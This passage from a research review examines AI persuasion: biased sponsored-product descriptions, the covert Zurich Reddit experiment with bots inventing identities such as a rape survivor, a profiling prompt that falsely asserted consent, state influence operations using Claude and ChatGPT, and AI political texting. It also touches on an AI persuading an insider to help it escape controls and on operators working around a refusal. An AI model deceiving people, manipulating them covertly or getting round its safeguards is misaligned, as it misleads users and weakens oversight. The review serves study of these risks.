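Companies can profit from persuasive chatbots by having them recommend sponsored products. Salvi and colleagues examined how models do this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), in which chatbots described books, some of them sponsored, to shoppers.

The models described sponsored and ordinary books in the same way unless the researchers instructed them to persuade. With that instruction, they used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for ordinary ones. They also more often tailored their praise of sponsored books to the shopper (by 65 points), embellished it (43 points) and mentioned the books' popularity with others (33 points).

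They also steered people away from books without a sponsor. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. They wrote about 67 more words about each sponsored book. With a subtler version of the instruction, the difference shrank to 29 words, which a shopper would find harder to notice.

These figures describe the models' sales tactics rather than how much people bought, and a badly chosen book does little harm. But the method differs from that of the debates and political conversations, where participants could tell which side the model was on. Here the same assistant describes all of the options, so a shopper may mistake a biased comparison for neutral advice. As with paltering, the comparison could mislead even if every sentence in it were true. Someone could instruct an assistant to bias comparisons of job applicants,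 suppliers or policy proposals in the same way.

### Why AI labels have little effect

One proposed remedy is to tell people when a message comes from an AI. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed people AI-written messages about public policies, labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The labels also did not change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they intended to share them.

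Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. A better explanation than inattention is that a label tells people who wrote an argument but gives them no reason to think the argument is wrong. The debunking experiments support this. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told all participants that they were talking to an AI, and it still changed their minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that debunking also works when people think the AI is human. The AI's influence therefore does not seem to come from a special trust in machines that a label could remove or reinforce.

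Earlier studies were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But people can be moved by an argument they rate as unpersuasive. In another study from the survey, people who learned that an AI had written advice rated its author as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

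Information about a persuader's motives seems to be more effective at reducing persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved a chatbot's effect by showing participants its instructions. Both warnings give people a reason to doubt the chatbot, but a propagandist is unlikely to provide them voluntarily. Such doubt also has a drawback, since it made people in the economics study less likely to correct their mistakes.

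### Violence and betrayal

Signing a petition takes a minute and giving away 12p costs almost nothing. None of these experiments measured anything close to the acts in the catastrophic scenarios, such as attacking someone, or an employee helping an AI system escape its controls. The nearest was a question in the 2024 conspiracy study about joining a protest in support of the theory. Talking to the AI did not significantly reduce people's intention to join, perhaps because few had intended to in the first place.

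False beliefs can lead to violence. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) recounts how a theory that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America in 2020. But only a tiny fraction of the people who heard the theory can have set fires. Researchers can learn very little about such rare reactions from an average change in belief, and even a large experiment could miss them completely.

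Suppose researchers had followed all of the roughly 4,000 people in the 2026 conspiracy experiments and found that none of them went on to commit a violent act. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of people observed:

- Highest plausible rate: 3 ÷ 4,000 = 0.075%
- Among 100 million people: 0.00075 × 100,000,000 = 75,000

The real number could equally be close to zero. The experiment is too small to distinguish between the two possibilities, and the difference is enormous for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

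Persuading an engineer with access to an AI company's security systems to betray the company is also difficult, because the engineer has a career to lose, may face prosecution, and works with colleagues who might notice. But if AI is better at mobilising people who already agree than at converting opponents, as the petition experiments suggest it may be, the employee most at risk is one who already has a grievance or sympathises with the AI. That employee might need much less persuading than a loyal colleague.

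## The undisclosed field experiment on Reddit

Participants in the experiments described so far had agreed to be studied, and most were paid. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested language models on people who did not know they were being studied. The team posed as ordinary users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and posted comments written by the models, which were several times as likely as human comments to get credit for changing someone's view. There was a public outcry, and the team never published a full paper. The main results come from *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short draft the researchers circulated anonymously.

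### How the forum and the experiment worked

r/ChangeMyView has almost four million members. Someone posts an opinion with their reasons, and other users try to talk them out of it. Every direct reply has to challenge at least part of the view. A poster who reconsiders, even partly, awards the commenter a "delta" (∆). In one discussion reproduced in the draft, a user wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. A commenter suggested paying all teachers more instead, and the poster called this a good argument and awarded a delta.

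The researchers handled each new post in six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. A computer randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the "personalisation" condition only, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
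4. The system drafted 16 replies. In the "generic" condition, the models saw only the post, while in the personalisation condition they also saw the guesses. Both conditions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the "community aligned" condition, the drafts came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.
5. Another model judged the drafts in a knockout tournament until one was left.
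6. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes and never less than 10. The researchers say that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The profiling in the third step relied on a false statement to the model. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers wrote in the prompt that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, and told the model not to "worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

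### Invented identities

The accounts also made up life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that an account arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

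Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments in it and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of trauma, and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience. Earlier studies found that most human comments on the forum made no claim to authority of any kind, but the comparison is rough because those comments came from other discussions.

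A language model has never worked in a shelter or been a surrogate mother, so these claims were deception, and persuasion that relied on them was manipulation. They also make the results harder to interpret, because some of the AI's success may have come from the false biographies rather than better reasoning. Human commenters can lie about themselves too, but presumably most don't, whereas the AI could invent whatever biography suited the argument. Jaidka and Ahmed did not examine whether comments with invented identities won more deltas.

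### The results

The draft reports the share of comments in each condition that won a delta.

| Source of the comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalisation | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 6.7 |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 6.2 |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 3.3 |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | 1 |

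Personal information added only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This fits the Levers study, where personalisation also made little difference. The community-aligned condition, which used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, did about half as well as the other two. The training may not be the cause, because this condition used one model and the others used three.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the three AI conditions fair, but it doesn't extend to the comparison with people, because the researchers did not set aside a random group of posts for human persuaders. They compared the AI comments with whatever other users happened to write, so differences in the posts, timing or effort could account for part of the gap.

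### How much of the lead survives

#### Deleted posts

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 of them (45%) in the draft because they dropped every post that was later deleted. If people are more likely to delete a post when the discussion goes badly, the remaining posts would be the ones where deltas were easiest to win. That would inflate the AI's rate relative to the human rate unless the human rate also leaves out deleted posts, and it is unclear from the draft whether it does.

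The harshest assumption is that no AI comment on a deleted post won a delta. If the three conditions were also about equal in size, the calculation is:

- Average AI rate in the draft: (18.0 + 16.8 + 9.0) ÷ 3 = 14.6%
- Number of deltas: 0.146 × 478 = about 70
- Rate across all posts: 70 ÷ 1,061 = 6.6%
- Compared with people: 6.6 ÷ 2.7 = 2.4 times the human rate

A separate count gives a similar result. The researchers told Reddit users that the experiment's accounts had earned 137 deltas, and press reports put the total at 1,783 comments. This total is larger than the draft's, perhaps because the researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running.

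- Rate across all comments: 137 ÷ 1,783 = 7.7%
- Compared with people: 7.7 ÷ 2.7 = 2.9 times the human rate

Counting deleted posts therefore cuts the AI's average rate from more than five times the human rate to between two and three times. These lower figures may understate the AI's persuasiveness. Reddit's spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, according to a fuller copy of the 404 Media article on the site Administrata. A shadowban hides an account's comments from other users without telling the account holder, so hidden comments couldn't win deltas.

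#### The human comparison

The human rate of 2.7%, or about one delta for every 37 people, includes everyone who replied directly to a post. Some of them may have written only one sentence, repeated someone else's point or replied after the poster had stopped reading. The AI always posted the best of 16 drafts, and the typical comment in the archive was 226 words long. The researchers say that adjusting for how soon each comment appeared did not change the result, but they report no adjustment for length or effort.

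The researchers also made a stricter comparison with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and with a smaller group of "experts" who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The personalisation condition scored higher than 99% of the regular users and 98% of the experts.

However, those rankings depend on the 18.0% rate. The community aligned condition's 9.0% ranked only in the 88th percentile among regular users and the 75th among experts, and an AI with a rate of 7.7% would rank lower still. If the human figures already include deleted posts, the AI accounts as a group were better than most regular users but not exceptional, but if the human figures leave them out, the original rankings stand.

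Weak human competition probably explains part of AI's lead on Reddit, but it can't explain AI's lead in general. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI also beat expert debaters who had researched their issues in advance, practised for hours and stood to win cash bonuses.

#### What a delta measures

A delta is a public acknowledgement, and people give one partly out of good manners on a forum where they have asked to be challenged. It can mark a complete reversal or a small concession. The researchers had no before-and-after ratings of posters' opinions and did not contact anyone later to see whether the change had lasted. Jaidka and Ahmed note that forum members also questioned whether the researchers could be sure the posters were human.

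Most of these problems affect human and AI comments alike, so they don't explain why the AI earned more deltas, but they do make it less clear how far anyone's opinion moved. The false identities are an exception, because a poster may find it awkward to withhold a delta from someone who has just described being raped, whatever they think of the argument.

#### Whether anyone noticed

The draft also reports that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, and suggests that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. The forum's rules appear to discourage such accusations, which weakens this evidence. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure members that they could discuss fake AI accounts without breaking Rule 3. Even if the comments fooled readers, Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed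 AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them.

### The claim about existential risk

The draft describes the AI's 98th and 99th percentile scores as "critically approaching thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The draft cites *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). This Google DeepMind paper proposes a way to classify progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people.

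The paper grades systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is measured against adults who have the relevant skill. A system at the 50th percentile is "Competent", one at the 90th is "Expert", one at the 99th is "Exceptional", and one that outperforms everyone is "Superhuman". Generality separates "narrow" systems, which do one clearly defined task, from "general" ones, which do a wide range of tasks.

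Morris and colleagues associate existential risk mainly with general systems that score at least "Exceptional". Their example is an AI that outperforms its human operators at a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a badly specified goal. They expect the risks of narrow systems to come mostly from how people use them. Two of their examples of narrow systems at the 99th percentile are the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, neither of which threatened humanity.

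The Reddit experiment measured only one task, winning deltas, so even a true 99th-percentile score would not bring a system close to the paper's threshold, which also requires generality. The models behind the accounts could do many other things, but the experiment did not test whether they did them at that level. The draft took the percentile from the paper but left out the generality requirement.

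The levels are also categories that Morris and colleagues proposed, not measured points where danger begins. The paper mentions "targeted manipulation" as a risk, but at a much lower level, where people use AI as a consultant. Persuasion could still contribute to a catastrophe, for instance if someone misused it on a large scale, but a high ranking on r/ChangeMyView is not evidence that this threshold is near.

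### The aftermath

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and told their members on 26 April, in an announcement preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025). The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They wanted the university to apologise publicly, review how it had approved the study, require researchers to get moderators' permission in future and do what it could to prevent publication.

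They also said the researchers had originally planned to use arguments based on people's values, but switched to personalised arguments and arguments from specially trained models without going back to the ethics committee.

The committee had seen the proposal in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarisation. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. According to the draft, the committee approved the study, while the university stresses that the committee's advice was not legally binding. The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and told participants nothing until the experiment was over.

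After the complaint, the committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before a study begins. But it judged the study's risks, such as trauma, to be minimal, and said that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the importance of the insights. It also said it had no legal power to stop publication.

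Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned all the experiment's accounts. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. They apologised to the forum and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

It was unclear at the time who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had started the experiment only after leaving in September 2024, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university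 does not appear to have announced the outcome of its internal investigation, nor Reddit the outcome of its legal demands.

### Whether the knowledge justified the deception

The researchers argued that society needs to know how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory, and that people behave differently when they know a machine is trying to persuade them. They also chose a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views, so their accounts supplied something posters had requested. On this view, one more counterargument does a poster little harm, while platforms learn about a threat that less scrupulous groups could already be exploiting.

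Critics objected to the lack of consent and the harm to the forum. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks, even when these are low.

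The moderators do not oppose all research, and they say they have helped more than a dozen academic teams. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. That method avoids the deception, but it can't show whether a new argument would have changed the poster's mind, because the poster can't respond to it.

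The researchers have a reasonable case for hiding that an AI wrote the comments, since a label might have led people to skip them. The case for the rest of the deception is much weaker. They could have told the models not to invent identities, which would have made the experiment less harmful and more informative, because any remaining lead would have come from the arguments. They also did not need to profile people without consent to find out whether AI could win deltas, and the profiling made no detectable difference.

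Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". An experiment that deceives people needs to produce important knowledge to justify the deception. This one had no randomised human comparison and no follow-up, and more than half of its posts were missing from the analysis, so it gave no reliable estimate of AI's persuasive advantage over people.

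### What field experiments add, and why this one is hard to repeat

The experiment had strengths that paid studies lack. The posters had chosen their own subjects and written down opinions they apparently cared about. Nobody paid them to read the replies, and the AI's comments had to compete with everyone else's. Critics of the paid experiments say that winning people's attention is harder than persuading them, and the AI accounts did both on r/ChangeMyView. But attention is unusually easy to get there, because posters ask to be contradicted.

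*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a larger field experiment, which randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

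| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a two-option policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla attributes this to the chatbot's inability to force users into a persuasive conversation. On r/ChangeMyView, the poster has already started one. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that hidden AI persuaders are much more effective where people are already arguing than where they have come for help with something else. The eight-week study tested only one policy, so a subject that users raise more often could produce a larger effect.

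Kalla's design also shows that researchers can test covert persuasion on people enrolled in a study, without sending fake accounts into a community that forbids them. Researchers can also disclose the AI, as others at the University of Zurich did in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025). The labelled bot still widened the range of arguments people made, though that is different from changing someone's mind.

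Disclosure can also change who pays attention. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) used an openly labelled AI account to debate people in YouTube comments. YouTube removed many of the account's first comments, probably as spam, and one user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. Labels made no significant difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but its participants had agreed to read the messages, whereas people on a real platform can see the label and scroll past.

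Nobody is likely to repeat the Zurich experiment in its original form. The university's ethics committee now intends to consult online communities first, and Reddit says it has improved its tools for detecting accounts like those used in the experiment. Researchers can't easily recheck the original results either, because the public archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment. A new study would also need a reliable human baseline, which is harder to get as more people use AI to write their comments.

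## Evidence from campaigns, influence operations and harmed users

Propagandists and political campaigns already use language models on the public, but they rarely publish comparisons between the people they targeted and those they didn't. Outsiders have to rely on AI companies' reports about accounts they have banned, vendors' sales figures, an accidental experiment on a petition site, and lawsuits. These sources describe in detail how people used the models but say much less about whether anyone changed their mind.

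### How influence operations use the models

A social network usually discovers an influence operation once its posts are circulating. An AI company can see operators plan the campaign and write the material, but can't see what they do after they publish it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used its Claude models. The company disrupted all nine between December 2025 and August 2026. The table covers the eight that Anthropic rated on the Breakout Scale, which grades from 1 to 6 how far an operation's material has spread.

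| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Manuals, fake personas, propaganda in six languages | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
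| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the United Arab Emirates | UN testimony, files on politicians, about 300 fake accounts | Several social media platforms | 3 |
| Supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League party | 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Videos on three platforms, no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | 2 |
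| Turkish firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Software for targeting voters and running about 1,000 fake accounts | No sign of real communities sharing the material | 2 |
| Iranian opposition group in exile | Impersonating an activist, fake spokespeople | Mostly the group's own media | 2 |
| Kenyan political operator | Tweets in batches of 50 | None outside the operation's own network | 1 |

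Most of these operators wanted the model to produce large amounts of text and do office work more than to argue well. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The Russians in the Central African Republic had Claude score the station's journalists and recommend whom to fire. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operators attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

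Anthropic found that most of the material drew little or no engagement from real people. The widest audiences came through state media, which already had listeners and viewers. In one case, four people used Claude to edit text for Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik, which let a single employee produce much more than before. One of the resulting Telegram posts got about 2,000 views, and other text went out on air.

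OpenAI's reports describe a similar pattern. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Typical posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

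OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and cartoons attacking American trade policy. Most of the posts got little or no response. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

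#### A conversation in a real person's name

The Iranian exile case most resembles the persuasion experiments because it involved two-way conversation. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then had it hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

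The model benefited from trust that an activist had built over years, an advantage that no experiment described so far has tested. Anthropic could not measure whether the conversations changed anyone's views. The conversations may have been dangerous whether or not they persuaded anyone, because the operation also sorted people in Iran by political alignment and arrest history, and such records could be used against them.

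### How companies judge reach

Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. It measures how far material travels from where it started:

- Category 1 material stays in one community on one platform.
- Category 2 material appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation's own network, or spreads on only one platform.
- Category 3 material spreads among real users on several platforms.
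- Category 4 material crosses into other media, such as radio or newspapers.
- Category 5 material gets help from celebrities or other people with large followings.
- Category 6 material triggers a policy response or a call for violence.

The scale is useful because outsiders can often see where a story has appeared, but it does not measure persuasion. A radio station can broadcast propaganda to listeners who don't believe it. The scale also suits mass campaigns better than targeted ones. The operators of the Emirati campaign wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, where the intended audience was small but influential. Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony reached that audience.

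The ratings also involve judgement. OpenAI says Category 3 requires some sign that material has reached authentic audiences, and it put the Burke campaign at the lower end of that category. Anthropic also rated the Bangladeshi operation Category 3 after finding matching videos on several platforms, but it reported no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

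View counts can mislead too. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, but the figures came from the operators' own software, which also let customers choose how many artificial views to buy. Anthropic saw a request for one million of these views on the prime minister's account.

The companies can report only the operations they catch, and they often catch them early. They cannot see someone who runs an open model on a private computer, and the operations they missed may have been more competent. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that most of the operations these two companies caught had small audiences.

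#### A fake that reached a large audience

Some fakes do spread. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, as Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia.

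The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim to people who asked about it. Brandt attributes this to a "data void", a period when a rumour is online but no reliable source has yet answered it. Chatbots can therefore spread propaganda even when nobody has instructed them to persuade. People who ask a chatbot about a rumour may also trust its answer more than a post from an unknown account. The video's view count doesn't measure how many viewers believed it or voted differently.

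Future influence operations may need fewer people. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) described tests of whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards removed, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Using fewer people would make propaganda cheaper to produce but would not by itself provide an audience.

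### AI in the 2026 American midterms

#### Conversations by text message

American campaigns have begun using AI to hold the kind of conversations with voters that the experiments test. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes companies that train chatbots to answer voters' texts in a candidate's style. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target.

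Few recipients have a conversation. Vector Political told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1% of the number of texts. Deseret News (2026) reports that a political committee in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race hired Convos to message more than 1 million voters and got just over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, also about 1%. Vector also says that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts.

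- Lowest share having a long exchange: 5% × 10% = 0.5% of recipients
- Highest share: 10% × 20% = 2% of recipients

The people who reply are probably unusual. Some may already support the candidate, and others may enjoy arguing with a machine. These figures also come from companies with a product to sell.

Vendors say their clients prefer not to discuss the technology publicly, which makes it hard for researchers to find out how common it is. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI forbids using its products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate. A vendor that wanted to comply would need another company's model.

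#### Voters who ask a chatbot

Some voters consult chatbots on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week before the election. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In 0.01%, people asked whom or what to vote for, and requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up 0.002%.

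The last two percentages represent very few conversations. Even if the whole sample were American, 0.01% would be 25 conversations and 0.002% would be five. The percentages are good evidence that such requests were rare on Claude that week, but they are not precise estimates. They also exclude any misuse that Anthropic's methods did not detect.

Political use of Claude rose as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. The voter experiments suggest that AI would have the most influence in these same contests.

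Surveys give different impressions of how many voters get election information from AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) cites a survey in which about 40% of voters had received election details through an AI search summary. People may read these summaries without thinking of themselves as using AI.

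Bode and Groome also describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that chatbots and search summaries answered most practical questions about voting correctly 92–95% of the time, but were less accurate in Spanish. An error about a polling place or a deadline could stop someone from voting without changing any of their opinions.

#### What campaigns spent on AI-made advertisements

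By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified more than $137 million in spending on 220 AI-made ads, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, Xinhua reported. The project called its figure "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. After the 2026 election, Nieman Lab reported a total of $187 million.

Campaigns spent most of this money on showing the ads, and they would presumably have spent much of it on advertising anyway. Some ads used AI only in place of stock footage. The increase shows that campaigns now find AI convenient for making videos, but not that these videos persuade better than the ones they replaced.

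Labelling a campaign video as AI-generated may make it less persuasive. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research in which voters paid closer attention to videos with noticeable AI disclaimers but trusted them less and were less receptive to their message. Labels on written policy arguments made no significant difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. One plausible reason is that a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a video persuades partly as a record of something that happened, and an AI label gives viewers reason to doubt that it did happen.

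#### Whether AI changed any votes

None of these figures measures votes. A campaign could better estimate the effect on votes by randomly choosing which neighbourhoods receive AI texts and comparing their election results with those of the other neighbourhoods. None of the vendors Javaid interviewed described such a test.

An effect would be hard to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1% of the people a campaign texts have a conversation, and one in ten of those changes their vote as a result. The second figure is generous, given the small shifts that Lin and colleagues measured in the 2024 presidential race. Even so, the campaign would change the votes of only 0.1% of the people it texted.

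- Share of recipients who change their vote: 1% × 10% = 0.1%
- Votes gained per million people texted: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

A standard rule for planning experiments gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. In an evenly divided election, where each person's chance of supporting the candidate is about 0.5, the calculation is:

- People needed per group = 16 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.001² = 4 million

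An ordinary opinion poll, with a margin of error of about 3 points, is far too imprecise to detect an effect of a tenth of a point. A campaign could therefore win a thousand votes with AI texts without anyone being able to prove it, though that many votes would matter only in a very close race. Polls and election results would have revealed a 10-point swing across a whole electorate, so the lack of a measured effect is good evidence that AI texts have not caused one, but it is almost no evidence against an effect of a tenth of a point.

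### The petition tool on Change.org

The best measurement of AI persuasion on a public platform comes from a staggered product launch. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, eleven weeks before users in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used the delay as a natural experiment, meaning a comparison between groups that researchers did not assign.

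They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in American petitions after the launch with the change in Australian ones over the same period. Comparing the two countries only after the launch could mislead because they might differ for other reasons, and comparing only American petitions before and after could mislead because interest in petitions rises and falls with the news. Suppose the share of petitions that attract a comment falls from 40% to 36% in the countries with the tool, and from 38% to 36% in Australia.

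- Change with the tool: 36 − 40 = −4 points
- Change without it: 36 − 38 = −2 points
- Estimated effect of the tool: −4 − (−2) = −2 points

Australia's change is an estimate of what would have happened elsewhere without the tool. This works only if the countries would otherwise have followed similar trends. Corpus and colleagues checked that the trends were similar before the launch, and got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison.

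The researchers estimate that AI generated more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool. Access lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, and made its language more complex by about one and a half American school grades. It also made petitions more alike. Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool to be much better written and much more persuasive.

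Yet the petitions did no better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). The tool may have done some harm or none, but it is unlikely to have raised the share by more than about a point. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. Among 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition, those who gained access to the tool between petitions had 25% lower odds of getting a comment on the second. But second petitions tended to do worse in every group, so the tool may account for only part of that drop.

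Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations. The tool may have improved the prose without adding the local knowledge that makes a petition convincing. Readers may have suspected that AI wrote the petition and trusted it less, though the site did not tell them this was possible. Or people may have cared less about a petition they had barely written and made less effort to share it. The study's data cannot show which is right. Another possibility is that petitions compete for the same readers, so if most of them improve together, none gains an advantage.

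Differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments in which talking to a model made people more likely to sign a petition. Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation in which the model urged them to sign, whereas the Change.org tool wrote a page that people first had to find. The tool also ran on a 2023 model, and Corpus and colleagues measured whether petitions crossed very low thresholds, not whether a few became huge successes. The study is strong evidence that text which readers rate as more persuasive can fail to achieve more, but weak evidence about what a current model could do in conversation.

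### Users harmed after weeks of conversation

The most serious harms attributed to chatbots' influence involve users who chose to use a chatbot and kept returning for weeks or months. Nobody had instructed the model to persuade them of anything.

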